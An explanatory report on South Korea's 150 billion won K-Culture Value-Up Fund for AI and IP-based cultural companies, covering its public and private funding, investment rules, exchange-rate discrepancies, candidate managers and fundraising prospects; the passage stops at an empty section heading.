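# South Korea's $108 million fund for AI and cultural exports

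## What did South Korea announce in July 2026?

On 22 July 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism and its financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, announced the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, a venture investment programme for companies that make music, drama, film, games and other cultural goods. Its target is 150 billion won, a little over $100 million. They assigned two thirds of the target to companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make content or that build on existing intellectual property. The other third is for companies that produce and distribute content more generally.

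On 22 July, the two bodies opened a competition among investment firms to manage the money. At that point there was a plan and a promise of public money, but the fund did not yet exist. *문체부·금융위, 1500억원 규모 'K컬처 밸류업 펀드' 조성* (송, 2026), a report in the business daily Etoday that follows the ministry's account, describes the public call for managers. Firms had a six-hour window on 12 August to submit proposals, and the ministry planned to name the winners in September.

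K-culture is the government's name for Korean cultural exports (music, drama, film, games and webtoons, which are comics drawn for scrolling on a phone) and for the food, beauty products and tourism sold alongside them. The government has set a target of 400 trillion won for K-culture and $110 billion for its exports, according to 김 (2026), in *400조 청사진 속 K컬처, 현장 체감 왜 다른가*. It groups these industries together because it believes that cultural content, such as a television drama, helps sell the other products. "One piece of content now expands across multiple industries," said Kim Kyung-hwa, the ministry's director general of cultural industry policy, as quoted by Lee (2026) in the Korea Times article *Korea bets $108 mil. on AI to fuel next wave of K-culture*.

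Intellectual property (IP), meaning the rights to a story, character, song or game, lets a company earn from that expansion. The owner of a successful webtoon can license it to a drama studio, then to a game developer, then to a toy maker, and collect a fee each time while keeping the rights. This matters to investors because a character can keep earning money for decades, while a film has only one release.

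### What a venture fund does

A venture fund pools money from several investors to buy stakes in young or growing companies. Each investor commits a sum at the start and leaves the choice of companies largely to the fund manager, also called the general partner. The manager negotiates the price of each stake, often advises the company, and tries to sell the stake some years later for more than the fund paid. The manager takes a fee and usually a share of any profit, and the rest of the proceeds goes to the investors.

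In 2021, Saehan Venture Capital, one of the firms that applied to manage the new money, put 23.3 billion won into Scatter Lab, which runs the AI character platform Zeta. Financial News, in *'KRW 150 Billion K-Culture' Three-Way Race Between Nautic, Midas and Saehan* (2026), gives the result as 3.5 times the invested capital, or about 82 billion won. The 2 billion won that Saehan put into the game maker Krafton in 2008 grew to 72.7 times the original sum, roughly 145 billion won. Firms competing for a mandate highlight deals like these. Venture portfolios normally also contain companies that return little or nothing, and gains on the successful ones have to cover those losses.

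A fund can take a stake by buying convertible bonds instead of ordinary shares. These bonds are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. Midas Private Equity, another applicant, bought 33 billion won of them when the fan-platform company be my friends took over Dreamus Company. Funds that specialise in culture can also back a single film or series in return for part of its income.

Unlike a grant, which a company keeps if it does what it promised, an investment gives the state a share of the business that it can sell later. The culture ministry's older investment programme, the K-Content Fund, put 22.2 billion won into Krafton, which listed on the stock exchange in 2021. The Asia Business Daily, in *13.1x Returns from K-Content Fund by Ministry of Culture*, counts Krafton among the investments that brought the ministry a profit.

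The cost of the K-Culture Value-Up Fund can't be determined from its size and won't be known for years, because it depends on how well the managers invest. The public investors will get their money back with a gain if the managers choose well, but the state could lose most of what it put in if they choose badly.

### Where the 150 billion won comes from

The culture ministry is putting in 50 billion won from its budget. Another 30 billion won comes from the state-run Korea Development Bank and the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, a public fund at the bank. The managers must raise at least 70 billion won more from private investors.

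The second of these contributions is new, because the National Growth Fund had never before joined a ministry's own investment fund, according to The Asia Business Daily, in *Government to Establish 150 Billion Won K-Culture Fund... Expanding Large-Scale Content Investment*. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund supplies the state's part of the National Growth Fund, a five-year programme of finance for strategic industries. The Financial Services Commission, in *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025), put the programme at 150 trillion won. A week before the culture announcement, 박 and 김 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원* that the government now plans to enlarge it to 200 trillion. Some coverage confused the two funds. BizHanKook, in *150 Billion Won ‘National Growth Fund’ to be Created to Foster K-Culture* (2026), describes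 the whole culture fund as a national growth fund, although the bank and its strategic fund supply only a fifth of the target.

Despite its singular name, the programme consists of two funds, each with its own manager. Financial News gives the public commitment to each, and the private share follows by subtraction:

| Billion won | Public money | Private money sought | Target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
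| AI and IP fund | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Content innovation fund | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Whole programme | 80 | 70 | 150 |

The AI and IP fund is for Korean companies that use AI to plan and make content, or that use IP from games, video or music in a K-culture business. The content innovation fund is for companies that produce and distribute content. Lee calls this second group "traditional" content production, which fits the description of the companies' work but is an odd match for "innovation" in the fund's official name.

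Public money makes up half of the AI and IP fund and 60% of the content innovation fund, so the state is asking private investors to provide a larger share of the AI and IP fund. Officials may have expected AI and IP to attract private capital more easily, or the difference may just reflect how they rounded the sums.

Officials said the main reason for the new programme was the small size of earlier funds. Earlier state-backed culture funds mostly held around 50 billion won each, 송 reports, which limited what they could do for expensive productions. A manager spreading risk across ten investments can put about 5 billion won into each from a 50 billion won fund, and about 10 billion from a fund twice as large. For a costly drama or game, that difference can decide whether the manager invests at all.

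The programme's total is three times the previous fund size, as the Asia Business Daily reports, but neither of its two funds is that large. The AI and IP fund is twice the usual size, and the content innovation fund, at 50 billion won, is the same size as the funds that officials had found too small. The AI and IP fund is also smaller than a game IP fund that the ministry had formed with the game company Nexon a month earlier. Kim (2026), in *S. Korea, Nexon launch record 120 billion won IP fund*, reported that the game fund totalled 120 billion won, with 60 billion from the ministry and 58.8 billion from Nexon. The ministry therefore put more of its own money into the game fund than into the whole K-Culture Value-Up Fund.

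### Is it $108 million for AI?

According to Lee's headline, Korea was betting $108 million on AI. The article itself is worded more carefully and gives the correct breakdown of the money, but the headline alone is misleading in several respects.

Only 50 billion of the 150 billion won, a third of the total, comes from the ministry's budget. Other public money adds 30 billion, bringing the public share to 80 billion, or 53%. The remaining 70 billion, from private investors, was still a target on the day of the announcement, and the managers who would have to raise it had not yet been appointed.

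A third of the programme goes to the content innovation fund, which has no AI purpose in any of the published descriptions. The AI and IP fund covers two kinds of business that may have little to do with each other. For example, a studio that turns a popular game into a stage musical without using AI would seem to qualify because it is using IP.

The accounts differ on how much must go to AI, but both put the minimum far below the headline figure. According to 송, the manager of the AI and IP fund must invest 25% of the fund's target in AI content companies and another 25% in companies that use IP. That would guarantee AI content companies 25 billion won (about $17 million), or one sixth of the programme. Lee describes a single 25% requirement for companies that do either, which the manager could meet with IP deals alone, leaving no guaranteed money for AI. 송's version is more detailed and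 more likely to reflect the terms of the call, since Lee's "or" could easily come from shortening them.

A manager who finds AI companies attractive, as many investors do in late 2026, can invest much more in them than the minimum. The headline might also come true in a looser sense, because generative AI (software that produces text, images, video or music from instructions) is becoming an ordinary tool, and a company backed for its IP may well use it. But a company that uses AI doesn't necessarily spend the investment on it. A studio could qualify by using AI for its visual effects and spend most of the money on actors, writers and marketing.

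The fund would be more fairly described as a plan to invest 150 billion won in Korean culture companies. A little over half of the money would be public, and AI is one of the plan's stated priorities.

### Why the dollar figures disagree

The $108 million figure is also a problem because it equals 150 billion won only at about 1,389 won to the dollar, and the won was trading far from that rate in July 2026.

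The won closed at 1,473.4 to the dollar in Seoul on 21 July, the day before the announcement (김, 2026, *원·달러 환율, 5.0원 내려···5거래일째 1400원대 마감*), and in the 1,460s every day from 23 to 28 July (김, 2026, *차근차근 낮아지는 환율···1462.4원 마감*). The programme comes to $101.8 million at the 21 July close and between $102 million and $103 million at the following week's rates. Two days after the announcement, Outlook Respawn's *South Korea Launches $102M State Fund for AI and Cultural Exports* (2026) used a similar conversion and put the public 80 billion won at $54.3 million. Its conversion is better for the date, although "State Fund" in the title has the same weakness as The Korea Times's headline.

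The $108 million figure probably comes from an out-of-date exchange rate. On the same afternoon, the Korea Times also published Jun (2026), *Won tests foothold in 1,400s as dollar risks linger*, which reported that the won had only just recovered to below 1,500 to the dollar. Kim's report on the Nexon fund in June contains a similar error: it converts 120 billion won to $87 million, which implies a rate of 1,379. According to 김 (2026), *원·달러 환율, 0.9원 상승한 1555.8원 마감*, the won closed in the 1,500s on every trading day from 15 May to 2 July, so the Nexon fund was worth at most $80 million. The two English-language reports, published a month apart, thus used nearly the same rate, and neither matched the market. Lee's article carries a note that the newspaper published it with the help of generative AI, but there is no evidence that the figure came from the AI.

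The won moved so much in 2026 that almost any figure around $100 million was correct at some point. On 2 July, when the won closed at 1,555.8 to the dollar, its weakest level since March 2009, 150 billion won was worth $96 million. By 25 August the rate had reached 1,386.1 (김, *원·달러 환율, 상승 마감···1300원대는 5거래일째*, 2026), which made $108 million correct about a month after the headline. In late October the rate was in the low 1,320s (이데일리, *환율, 5거래일째 연저점…금통위 이후 원화 강세 지속*, 2026), making the programme worth about $113 million. These changes would not have mattered to a Korean studio that pays its staff in won, and comparisons with earlier Korean funds are safer in won.

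## How does the fund turn public money into investments?

The culture ministry and the Financial Services Commission will leave the choice of companies to private fund managers, and the choice of managers to Korea Growth Investment Corporation (K-Growth). BizHanKook describes K-Growth as the manager of the state's "mother fund", usually called a fund of funds in English, which invests in other investment funds rather than directly in companies.

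This arrangement spares officials from pricing a stake in a game studio, which few of them know how to do. It also tests the managers, since one who can't persuade private investors to join can't form the fund, and the state keeps its money. But managers who earn a share of the profits will look for profitable companies, whether or not those companies do much for Korean culture. The state tries to correct for this with investment obligations, which require the manager to put a minimum share of the fund into purposes the state chooses.

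### The path of one won

For every won of the culture ministry's 50 billion, the Korea Development Bank and the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund together add 0.6 won, and the managers must raise another 1.4 won from private investors. If they succeed, the fund will have three won for each won from the ministry.

At first, K-Growth only commits the public money. The manager has to raise the private share before the fund can start, and managers usually collect cash from their investors in instalments as they find companies to back. So money the state commits in 2026 may not reach a company until some years later.

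Suppose the AI and IP fund pays 5 billion won for new shares in a webtoon studio and gets a tenth of the company. (These figures are invented and leave out the manager's fee and share of profit.) Because the shares are new, the 5 billion goes to the studio, which can spend it on artists, software or licences. If the manager bought existing shares from the founder, the money would go to the founder instead of the studio.

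The fund recovers its money when it sells its stake in the studio. A larger company may buy the whole studio, another investor may buy the fund's shares, or the studio may list on the stock exchange, where the manager can sell them. If the studio is worth 100 billion won by then and has issued no more shares, the fund's 10% stake brings in 10 billion. Public investors supplied half of the fund, so they get 5 billion, twice their 2.5 billion share of the original price. If nobody wants the shares, the money stays in the studio until the fund has to close, and the manager may then have to accept whatever price is offered.

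When the fund invests in a single film or series, it receives a share of the revenue. Suppose it pays 5 billion won of a film's 20 billion won budget in return for a quarter of what remains for investors after the cinemas and distributor take their cuts. If 16 billion won remains, the fund gets 4 billion and loses 1 billion. Such a deal usually pays out sooner than a stake in a company. But the fund earns nothing from sequels, games or merchandise unless the contract includes them, whereas a shareholder in the studio benefits from whatever the studio earns on them.

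### How the National Growth Fund works

The money from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund is raised by selling bonds, which the government promises to repay if the fund can't. Under the plan in the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), the Korea Development Bank manages the strategic fund and contributes enough to cover the interest. The bonds are to raise 75 trillion won over five years. Another 75 trillion is supposed to come from investors including financial companies, pension funds and individual savers, for a total of 150 trillion won in the original National Growth Fund programme. Its headline size, like that of the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, therefore includes a great deal of private money.

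The programme also includes 1 trillion won of tax money from the 2026 budget, which the plan subordinated so that it would absorb losses before other investors do. For the same year, the government asked the National Assembly to guarantee 15 trillion won of bonds, according to the Asia Business Daily's *150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund to Support Cultural Content Industry*. If losses exceed the budget contribution and the strategic fund can't repay its bonds, the guarantee leaves taxpayers responsible for the rest.

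When the programme launched in December 2025, the Financial Services Commission assigned most of the money to infrastructure (50 trillion won) and low-interest loans (50 trillion) rather than venture investment. Another 15 trillion was for buying stakes in companies directly, and 35 trillion was for what the commission calls indirect equity investment, made through funds that other firms manage. The K-Culture Value-Up Fund works this way.

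The commission set up a two-tier process for the programme's own investments, with an investment deliberation committee and a fund management deliberation committee. A third committee, made up of outside experts, advises on strategy but doesn't decide on individual projects. Officials presented a second batch of what they call megaprojects to this third committee at a meeting in April 2026, according to the Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026).

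*국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화* (박, 2026) reports that the programme had approved more than 32 trillion won of support by early December 2026. The 30 billion won that the bank and the strategic fund promised to K-culture is less than a thousandth of that. So the culture fund matters much more to the culture ministry, whose 50 billion won it supplements, than to the National Growth Fund.

### How culture became eligible

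The strategic fund may support only the industries the law allows. The government designed it for semiconductors, AI, biotechnology, robots, batteries and similar fields. Culture was not yet among them in September 2025, but the Financial Services Commission said then that the programme would invest in games and other content once the government had revised the relevant legislation.

Two months later, on 18 November 2025, the commission announced that the Cabinet had approved the revision to the enforcement decree of the Korea Development Bank Act, the regulation that lists who may receive the money. The Asia Business Daily reports that the change added cultural content and suppliers of key minerals to the ten industries already on the list. The change took effect on 10 December, the day before the National Growth Fund's launch. The commission gave films, performances and K-pop concert venues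 as examples of what the programme could now support.

Being on the list made cultural companies eligible, but they still had to compete with chipmakers for investors' attention. Outside firms run the programme's usual funds, and a manager with a general mandate for advanced industries has little reason to learn how to value a drama studio. In May 2026 the Korea Development Bank and Shinhan Asset Management chose 11 firms to run funds worth 2.44 trillion won in total, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Indirect Investment GPs Finalized*. The seven categories included large funds, mergers and acquisitions, and mid-sized funds for AI and semiconductors.

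In a joint fund, the ministry contributes its priorities as well as money. The culture ministry already had an investment budget and a policy for the sector, so the strategic fund could add money without starting its own culture programme. For the commission, the culture fund is a small trial of a method it wants to use elsewhere. Son Young-chae, who heads the commission's National Growth Fund task force, said the commission would link the strategic fund to other ministries' funds in the same way, Lee reports.

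The two public investors can't afford the same level of losses, which could cause friction. The ministry is investing budget money and has no lender to repay, while the strategic fund owes its bondholders the full amount regardless of how the studios perform.

### What must the managers buy?

The minimums are shares of each fund's target size. 송 gives the fullest account of them, which works out as follows:

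| Minimum investment, billion won | AI and IP fund | Content innovation fund |
|---|---:|---:|
| K-culture companies | 50 | 25 |
| AI content companies | 25 | – |
| Companies that use IP | 25 | – |
| Content innovation companies | – | 7.5 |
| Target size of the fund | 100 | 50 |

The categories almost certainly overlap. If they didn't, the manager of the AI and IP fund would have to invest the whole 100 billion won to meet the minimums, which it normally couldn't do because its fee comes out of the fund. Most likely, the 25 billion for AI and the 25 billion for IP together make up the 50 billion for K-culture. The 7.5 billion in the content innovation fund probably counts towards that fund's 25 billion in the same way.

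On this reading, the obligations cover 75 billion won, half of the programme. The reported minimums don't require the other half to go to culture, although a manager who invested it in an unrelated industry, such as batteries, would have trouble winning the next mandate. The government counts food, beauty and tourism as K-culture, so even a cosmetics brand could qualify as a "K-culture company", depending on how the call for managers defines the term.

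Two English-language reports describe the rules differently. Lee reports a single 25% minimum for AI and IP combined, which could be met without any investment in AI. The Asia Business Daily says both funds put 15 to 25% of their capital into "the content field", also with no separate minimum for AI.

The Asia Business Daily's version looks like a shortened form of a sentence in 송's report. According to 송, the two funds are to put 15 to 25% into content, at least double the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund's share of the capital. The range therefore seems to combine two fixed minimums, 15% for the content innovation fund and 25% for the AI and IP fund. This rule makes sense for a public fund that may support only certain industries, because it guarantees that one of those industries receives at least twice what the fund put in.

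But the same sentence also supports Lee's version. If the manager had to put 25% into AI and another 25% into IP, both of which are content, the range should run from 15 to 50%. However, 송 explicitly states that the 25% applies to each of the two kinds of company, and only the wording of the call can settle the point.

Officials didn't announce how the Korea Development Bank and the strategic fund divide their 30 billion won, but the doubling rule gives a clue. If 25% is at least double the strategic fund's share of the AI and IP fund, that share is at most 12.5%, or 12.5 billion won. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 3.75 billion won in the content innovation fund. The strategic fund would then supply at most 16.25 billion won, about 11% of the whole programme, and the bank would supply at least 13.75 billion won of its own money.

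The minimums depend on the target, so they don't grow if a manager raises more than required. In a 125 billion won AI and IP fund, a 25 billion won minimum would be only a fifth of the money.

### Is the programme three times the usual size?

The programme consists of two funds, so it is fairer to compare their average size with the usual 50 billion won. That average is 75 billion won, one and a half times as large. A company could draw on the full 150 billion only if the two managers separately decided to back it.

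Even so, the bank and the strategic fund made the programme larger. Public money has traditionally supplied about 60% of the capital in funds backed by the Korea Fund of Funds, the state's older pool for venture investment, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Pension Funds and Financial Sector Commit 340 Billion Won*. At that rate, the ministry's 50 billion won would have supported about 83 billion won of funds. Adding 30 billion won of public money raises this to about 133 billion. The remaining 17 billion comes from asking private investors to supply half of the AI and IP fund instead of the usual 40%.

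The content innovation fund keeps the traditional size and 60% share of public money. The AI and IP fund is bigger, but it isn't large by the standards of the National Growth Fund. 박 counts 17 funds in that programme totalling 7.18 trillion won, an average of about 422 billion each. The culture ministry had already passed 100 billion won without the National Growth Fund, through a game fund with Nexon that Kim reports was the largest ever under the culture account of the Korea Fund of Funds. A single rich company can enlarge a culture fund as well as a state bank can, at least in games, where such companies exist.

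### Who bears the losses?

Before joining one of these funds, a private investor will want to know who bears losses first. Public and private investors can share losses in proportion to their stakes, or the state can agree to bear the first part of any loss alone, which makes the fund safer for the other investors.

Take a hypothetical fund of 100 billion won, half public and half private, that ends with 70 billion. With equal ranking, each side gets back 35 billion. If the state alone bears the first 10 billion of the loss, the two sides share only the remaining 20 billion. Private investors then lose 10 billion and get back 40 billion, while the state loses 20 billion and gets back 30 billion. The table gives the same calculation for other outcomes, leaving out fees:

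| Fund ends with (billion won) | Equal ranking: private / state | State bears first 10 billion: private / state |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 130 | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 |
| 90 | 45 / 45 | 50 / 40 |
| 70 | 35 / 35 | 40 / 30 |
| 40 | 20 / 20 | 25 / 15 |

The protection is never worth more than 5 billion won to private investors, because they would have borne only half of the first 10 billion won of losses anyway. It makes the biggest difference when the loss is small. If the fund ends with 90 billion won, private investors get all their money back, which a cautious pension fund may value more than a slightly better result after a very large loss.

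The reported terms of the K-Culture Value-Up Fund include no protection of this kind, either in 송's coverage of the call for managers or in Financial News's coverage of the shortlist. Public and private investors therefore probably rank equally, though a call can contain terms that newspapers leave out. The 1 trillion won cushion in the National Growth Fund doesn't change this by itself, because it belongs to the larger programme and none of the announcements extends it to private investors in the culture fund.

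Korea does offer such protection elsewhere. On 13 August 2026, the day after the deadline for proposals to manage the culture fund, the Ministry of SMEs and Startups launched the LP Growth Fund, a programme of about 1 trillion won. (LP stands for limited partner, an investor who puts money into a fund without managing it.) The ministry offers private investors put options and cover for first losses, and in return the state supplies a smaller part of the money (성, 2026, *연기금·금융권 벤처투자 끌어낸다…1조원 'LP성장펀드' 출범*). A put option is a right to sell at a price fixed in advance, which lets an investor leave a disappointing fund on known terms.

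In the LP Growth Fund, the state's share falls from the traditional 60% or so to 20%, the Asia Business Daily reports. Each public won then supports a fund of 5 won, compared with about 1.7 won at a 60% share and about 1.9 won in the K-Culture Value-Up Fund. The LP Growth Fund therefore attracts much more private money per public won, but the state takes more risk on each won it invests and could lose nearly all of its stake if the fund does badly. For example, if the state put 20 billion won into a 100 billion won fund and bore the first 10 billion won of losses, and the fund ended with 90 billion won, the state would lose half its money and private investors would lose nothing.

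These programmes also count some public bodies as private investors. The 18 institutions counted as private in the LP Growth Fund include the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea and the National Sports Promotion Fund. If K-Growth applies a similar definition, the culture fund's managers could raise part of their 70 billion won target from other public bodies, which would bring the state's exposure above the announced 80 billion won.

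The government can also attract investors by supplying more of the money itself. Two days before the culture announcement, it set up an 880 billion won fund for technologies that take a long time to pay off, such as new drugs and next-generation chips. According to 김 (2026), in *'8800억원 규모' 초장기기술투자펀드 신설···최대 15년 장기 투자*, that fund can run for up to 15 years and 77% of its money is public, so private investors have to supply less than a quarter.

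The culture fund asks private investors for nearly half of the money, and the reported terms include no special protection for them. 최 (2026) reports in *K콘텐츠펀드 수익률 '마이너스'에도 내년 정부 예산 32% 증액...운영개선 방안 마련 시급* that most categories of state-backed fund in this sector that closed in the past five years failed to make a profit. The culture fund's managers also have to raise money at about the same time as the LP Growth Fund, which was due to select managers in the last quarter of 2026. A bank or pension fund with a limited budget for venture investment could reasonably prefer the LP Growth Fund because it covers the investor's first losses.

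## Who manages the money, and has the private share been raised?

K-Growth was due to name the two fund managers in September 2026, but their names do not appear in press coverage up to early December. The last known report on the competition is a Financial News article of 3 September on the shortlist for the AI and IP fund. There is also no known coverage of a completed fund or a first investment. K-Growth may have announced its choice outside the national press, so the managers could already be at work.

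Until then the competition had kept to its timetable. K-Growth had a shortlist about three weeks after proposals closed on 12 August, and presentations were to follow in September. Financial News names three candidates for the AI and IP fund. It says only that K-Growth would choose one manager separately for the content innovation fund.

### The three candidates

Nautic Investment, Midas Private Equity and Saehan Venture Capital invest in quite different ways, so the choice between them could affect how much money reaches AI companies more than the reported 25% minimum does.

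Nautic buys whole companies. In 2025 it acquired Time Education, which makes educational content, and it now wants to introduce AI there and add smaller companies to the business. It has formed 14 funds, including one, backed by K-Growth, that reached the 100 billion won the government wants. With the new money, Nautic would probably take control of an established content company and use AI to cut its costs or extend its products. Two or three such purchases could use up most of the fund. None of the ten funds that Nautic has wound up lost money, but that could include funds that only returned investors' money after eight years.

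Midas likes deals with some protection, such as the convertible bonds it bought when be my friends took over Dreamus, which let the holder ask for repayment if the shares disappoint. It has put 70 billion won in total into K-beauty, advertising and content. Financial News doesn't mention Midas selling any of these investments, so it is unclear how well they have performed. A Midas fund might finance takeovers among fan platforms, and perhaps cosmetics companies if the call's definition of K-culture allows it.

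Saehan's past investments match the fund's purpose most closely. It has backed Scatter Lab, which makes AI characters; The Black Label, the singer Rosé's agency; and Makestar, which sells K-pop merchandise. It would probably buy minority stakes in young companies whose characters or performers can sell other products. Of the three, it also seems the most likely to put more than the minimum into AI.

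Saehan and Midas have both already invested in the company be my friends. Either could be tempted to use the new fund to support the company and protect its earlier investment, even at a price that is bad for the new fund's investors. The reported terms include no rule on this.

### What the multiples leave out

Financial News reports that Saehan's multiple on invested capital was 3.5 for Scatter Lab and 3.2 for The Black Label. The multiple is the money an investment has brought in, usually plus the estimated value of any shares still held, divided by the amount invested. Saehan put 42.5 billion won into The Black Label, so a multiple of 3.2 would mean a total of 136 billion won.

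A return multiple doesn't show how long the investment took. A return of 3.2 times is 47% a year over three years but 16% a year over eight. Financial News doesn't say when Saehan first invested in The Black Label, so readers can't calculate the yearly return from the article. For Scatter Lab, a return of 3.5 times since 2021 comes to roughly 28% a year over five years, before fees.

It's also unclear how much of this Saehan has received in cash. According to the article, the firm has exited investments, but it put more money into The Black Label in May 2026 and so still has a stake there. Any part of the 3.2 that comes from unsold shares could shrink before Saehan sells them.

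The bigger problem is that these are selected successes. If a 100 billion won fund made 3.5 times its money on a quarter of its investments and lost the rest, it would end with 87.5 billion won, a loss, but its manager could still advertise the 3.5 times return. The culture ministry's record has a similar gap between its best result and its overall return. The Asia Business Daily reports that one fund under the K-Content Fund returned 13.1 times the government's 20 billion won, while the K-Content Fund overall returned 1.54 times. The more successful fund had invested in the predecessor of Krafton, the game company behind Saehan's 72.7 times return, so much of the good publicity for both the ministry and Saehan comes from a single company.

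To compare the three candidates properly, K-Growth would need the results, dates and fees of every fund each firm has run. The firms may well have supplied this information, but the press coverage doesn't include it.

### How hard is it to raise 70 billion won?

Whoever is selected to manage the AI and IP fund must raise 50 billion won in private matching money, and the manager of the content innovation fund must raise 20 billion won. An unnamed industry official told Financial News that the ability to raise the 50 billion won would help decide who is selected.

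These are large sums for firms that specialise in content. Ilshin Venture Investment, which has financed Korean films since the mid-1990s, won three mandates from the culture ministry's accounts in 2026, for content, tourism and sports technology. It needs at least 19.2 billion won of private money for all three together, according to *"Military-Affiliated" Investment Firm Ilshin Venture Capital Expands Its Reach* (Won, 2026). The AI and IP fund alone requires more than two and a half times as much.

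Ilshin struggled to raise a smaller fund for cultural exports in 2024. Private investors were so slow to join that Ilshin extended the deadline twice, and the fund closed at 37.5 billion won eight months after Ilshin was selected. Krit Ventures took about six months to form a content fund of the same size in 2025. Asia Economy's *Krit Ventures Launches 37.5 Billion Won Global Content Fund* (2025) names two of its investors, the state-controlled Industrial Bank of Korea and the Japanese game company Square Enix.

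A manager can avoid much of this work by finding one rich company with its own reasons to invest. Nexon's 58.8 billion won in the June game fund would have covered the whole private share of the AI and IP fund. Herald Business reports that the game fund reserves some money for very early-stage developers. That presumably gives Nexon an early look at studios it may want to work with. An entertainment or game company could have similar reasons to join the K-Culture Value-Up Fund.

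Investment firms seem wary of raising sums like this. Financial News' *"Ouch, it's hot..." 55 Companies Throw Their Hats into the Ring* (2026) reports that when firms applied in September 2026 to run parts of the mostly public 15-year technology fund, 41 chose the category with a target of 80 billion won and only 14 chose the one with a target of 160 billion. The larger target meant raising around 36 billion won privately. That is less than the AI and IP fund requires, although the technology fund's investors had to accept a 15-year wait. Managers who failed to raise the money could lose access to further commitments for up to three years.

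A manager in the technology fund can meet the minimum after raising 90% of the private target. Under the same rule, the AI and IP fund could start with 45 billion won of private money, but no such allowance appears in the coverage of the culture fund.

### The K-Content and Media Strategic Fund

Two years earlier, in March 2024, the government had announced a similar but much larger fund, the K-Content and Media Strategic Fund. It was to reach 600 billion won in its first year and 1.02 trillion won by 2028. Like the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, it was meant to pay for large productions and keep their IP in Korean hands. K-Growth ran its master fund, a fund of funds.

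By November 2024 the fund had pledges of only about 200 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *The Government's Bold Promise to Raise 600 Billion Won Content Fund*. Eight institutions had agreed to contribute, subject to approval by their boards. Some were hardly private, including the Korea Development Bank, the Industrial Bank of Korea and the public broadcaster KBS. The total also probably includes 80 billion won that two ministries had budgeted, since Asia Economy's *Korea Growth Investment Corporation Appointed as Delegated Manager for K-Content Strategic Fund* describes a 200 billion won master fund as a joint public and private investment.

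The other 400 billion won was to come through sub-funds with their own managers. Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens K-Content Industry Competitiveness with Strategic Fund* reported in October 2024 that the ministries expected to set these up by December. A month later, the ministries had moved the date to the third quarter of 2025. An official at the science ministry blamed high interest rates and the uncertainty of investing in content.

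The ministries went ahead with the plan after the delay. In early 2025 they confirmed 190 billion won for the master fund and invited managers to apply for the sub-funds, according to Asia Economy's *Announcement of Selection for K-Content Jafund Management Company*. They wanted at least 226 billion won for acquiring IP, 100 billion for broadcasting and video technology and 74 billion for individual projects. The original figure of 600 billion won may include some money twice, because a master fund's money normally goes into its sub-funds.

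It is unclear how much the sub-funds raised. The Asia Business Daily lists the strategic fund among existing programmes whose funds were mostly around 50 billion won, so at least part of it went into operation. If the sub-funds were also about that size, the strategic fund didn't produce the large funds it was meant to, and the K-Culture Value-Up Fund is the government's next attempt to solve the same problem.

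The new plan has a much lower target, though. In 2024 the government hoped to turn 80 billion won of ministry money into 600 billion, or 7.5 won for each won from the budget. The culture fund needs three. A few banks or one large game company could also fill its private target of 70 billion won, which makes a repeat of the 2024 shortfall less likely.

### Why National Growth Fund managers raised money so easily

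The National Growth Fund had no such trouble in 2026. Its managers had raised 7.18 trillion won by the end of November, 89% more than the year's target of 3.8 trillion, according to 박. The target covered only blind funds, whose managers raise the money before they choose the companies. The blind funds alone also exceeded the wider plan for money invested through outside managers, which was 6.22 trillion won according to Herald Business' *National Sports Promotion Fund, Trade Insurance Fund commit capital in quick succession*.

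Managers backed by the Korea Fund of Funds had a much worse year raising matching money. On 30 June, *같은 정책펀드인데..매칭 자금 확보 온도차* (이데일리, 2026), in Edaily's Korean edition, described diverging moods among managers looking for this money. The gap was clear a month later. *We're Fed Up with the National Growth Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that the state gave 60 managers chosen in April only three months to form their funds, and most had to postpone to September. One manager lost two investors just before its fund was due to form. Meanwhile, Aju IB Investment, a National Growth Fund manager, attracted 200 billion won within three days of its selection.

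Song's explanation is mostly about bank rules. A bank must hold capital against each investment, based on the amount invested multiplied by a risk weight. Regulators cut the weight for the National Growth Fund from 400% to 100%. If a bank must hold 8% of the weighted amount, a 10 billion won investment now requires 0.8 billion won of capital instead of 3.2 billion, so the bank can invest four times as much with the same capital. Regulators also waived penalties for losses unless someone acted with intent or gross negligence.

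The choice of manager may matter less than whether banks get the same lower risk weight for investing in the K-Culture Value-Up Fund. With it, the managers could probably raise 50 billion won in a few days. Without it, they have to compete for the same investors as the 60 firms that missed their deadlines, and a bank would need four times as much capital for an investment in culture as for one in chips. It is unclear from published accounts whether the lower weight applies. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund supplies only a small part of the money, but the Financial Services Commission, which oversees banks, is a sponsor of the culture fund and has an interest in making its first joint fund with a ministry succeed.

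The 7.18 trillion won almost certainly doesn't include the culture fund. According to 박, the blind funds are for AI, semiconductors and other advanced industries, along with smaller companies. Eleven of the managers probably came from the selection in May. Others came from a second round that 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 2차 GP 확정…5000억 스케일업펀드 스틱 품으로* (2026) covered on 13 July, before the call for the culture fund opened. Even if the total included the culture fund's full 150 billion won, that would be about 2% of it, so the National Growth Fund's success is very weak evidence that anyone has invested in culture.

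The lack of news about the culture fund isn't yet a sign of failure either. Managers of state-backed funds have usually had around six months to form them, Song reports, and the three-month limit in 2026 was unusual. If K-Growth chose the managers in late September, a three-month limit would end in late December and a six-month limit in March 2027. The timing may also help the managers, since the National Growth Fund finished raising this year's blind funds in November and banks may now have more attention for smaller ones.

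## Why does the government invest in cultural exports, and what else does it spend?

Banks can join the K-Culture Value-Up Fund for profit alone. The government also hopes for a profit, but it gives wider reasons for investing public money. Dramas, films and games now cost more than many Korean companies can pay. Foreign platforms will pay, but they often keep the rights. A company that keeps its rights can earn from one story in several media, and popular culture encourages people abroad to buy Korean food and cosmetics. In *문화에 투자하라*, 이광재 (2026) ranks content with chips, AI and power grids as infrastructure that Korea must invest in. His view matters for future funds because he chairs the National Assembly's budget committee.

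### Rising costs and lost rights

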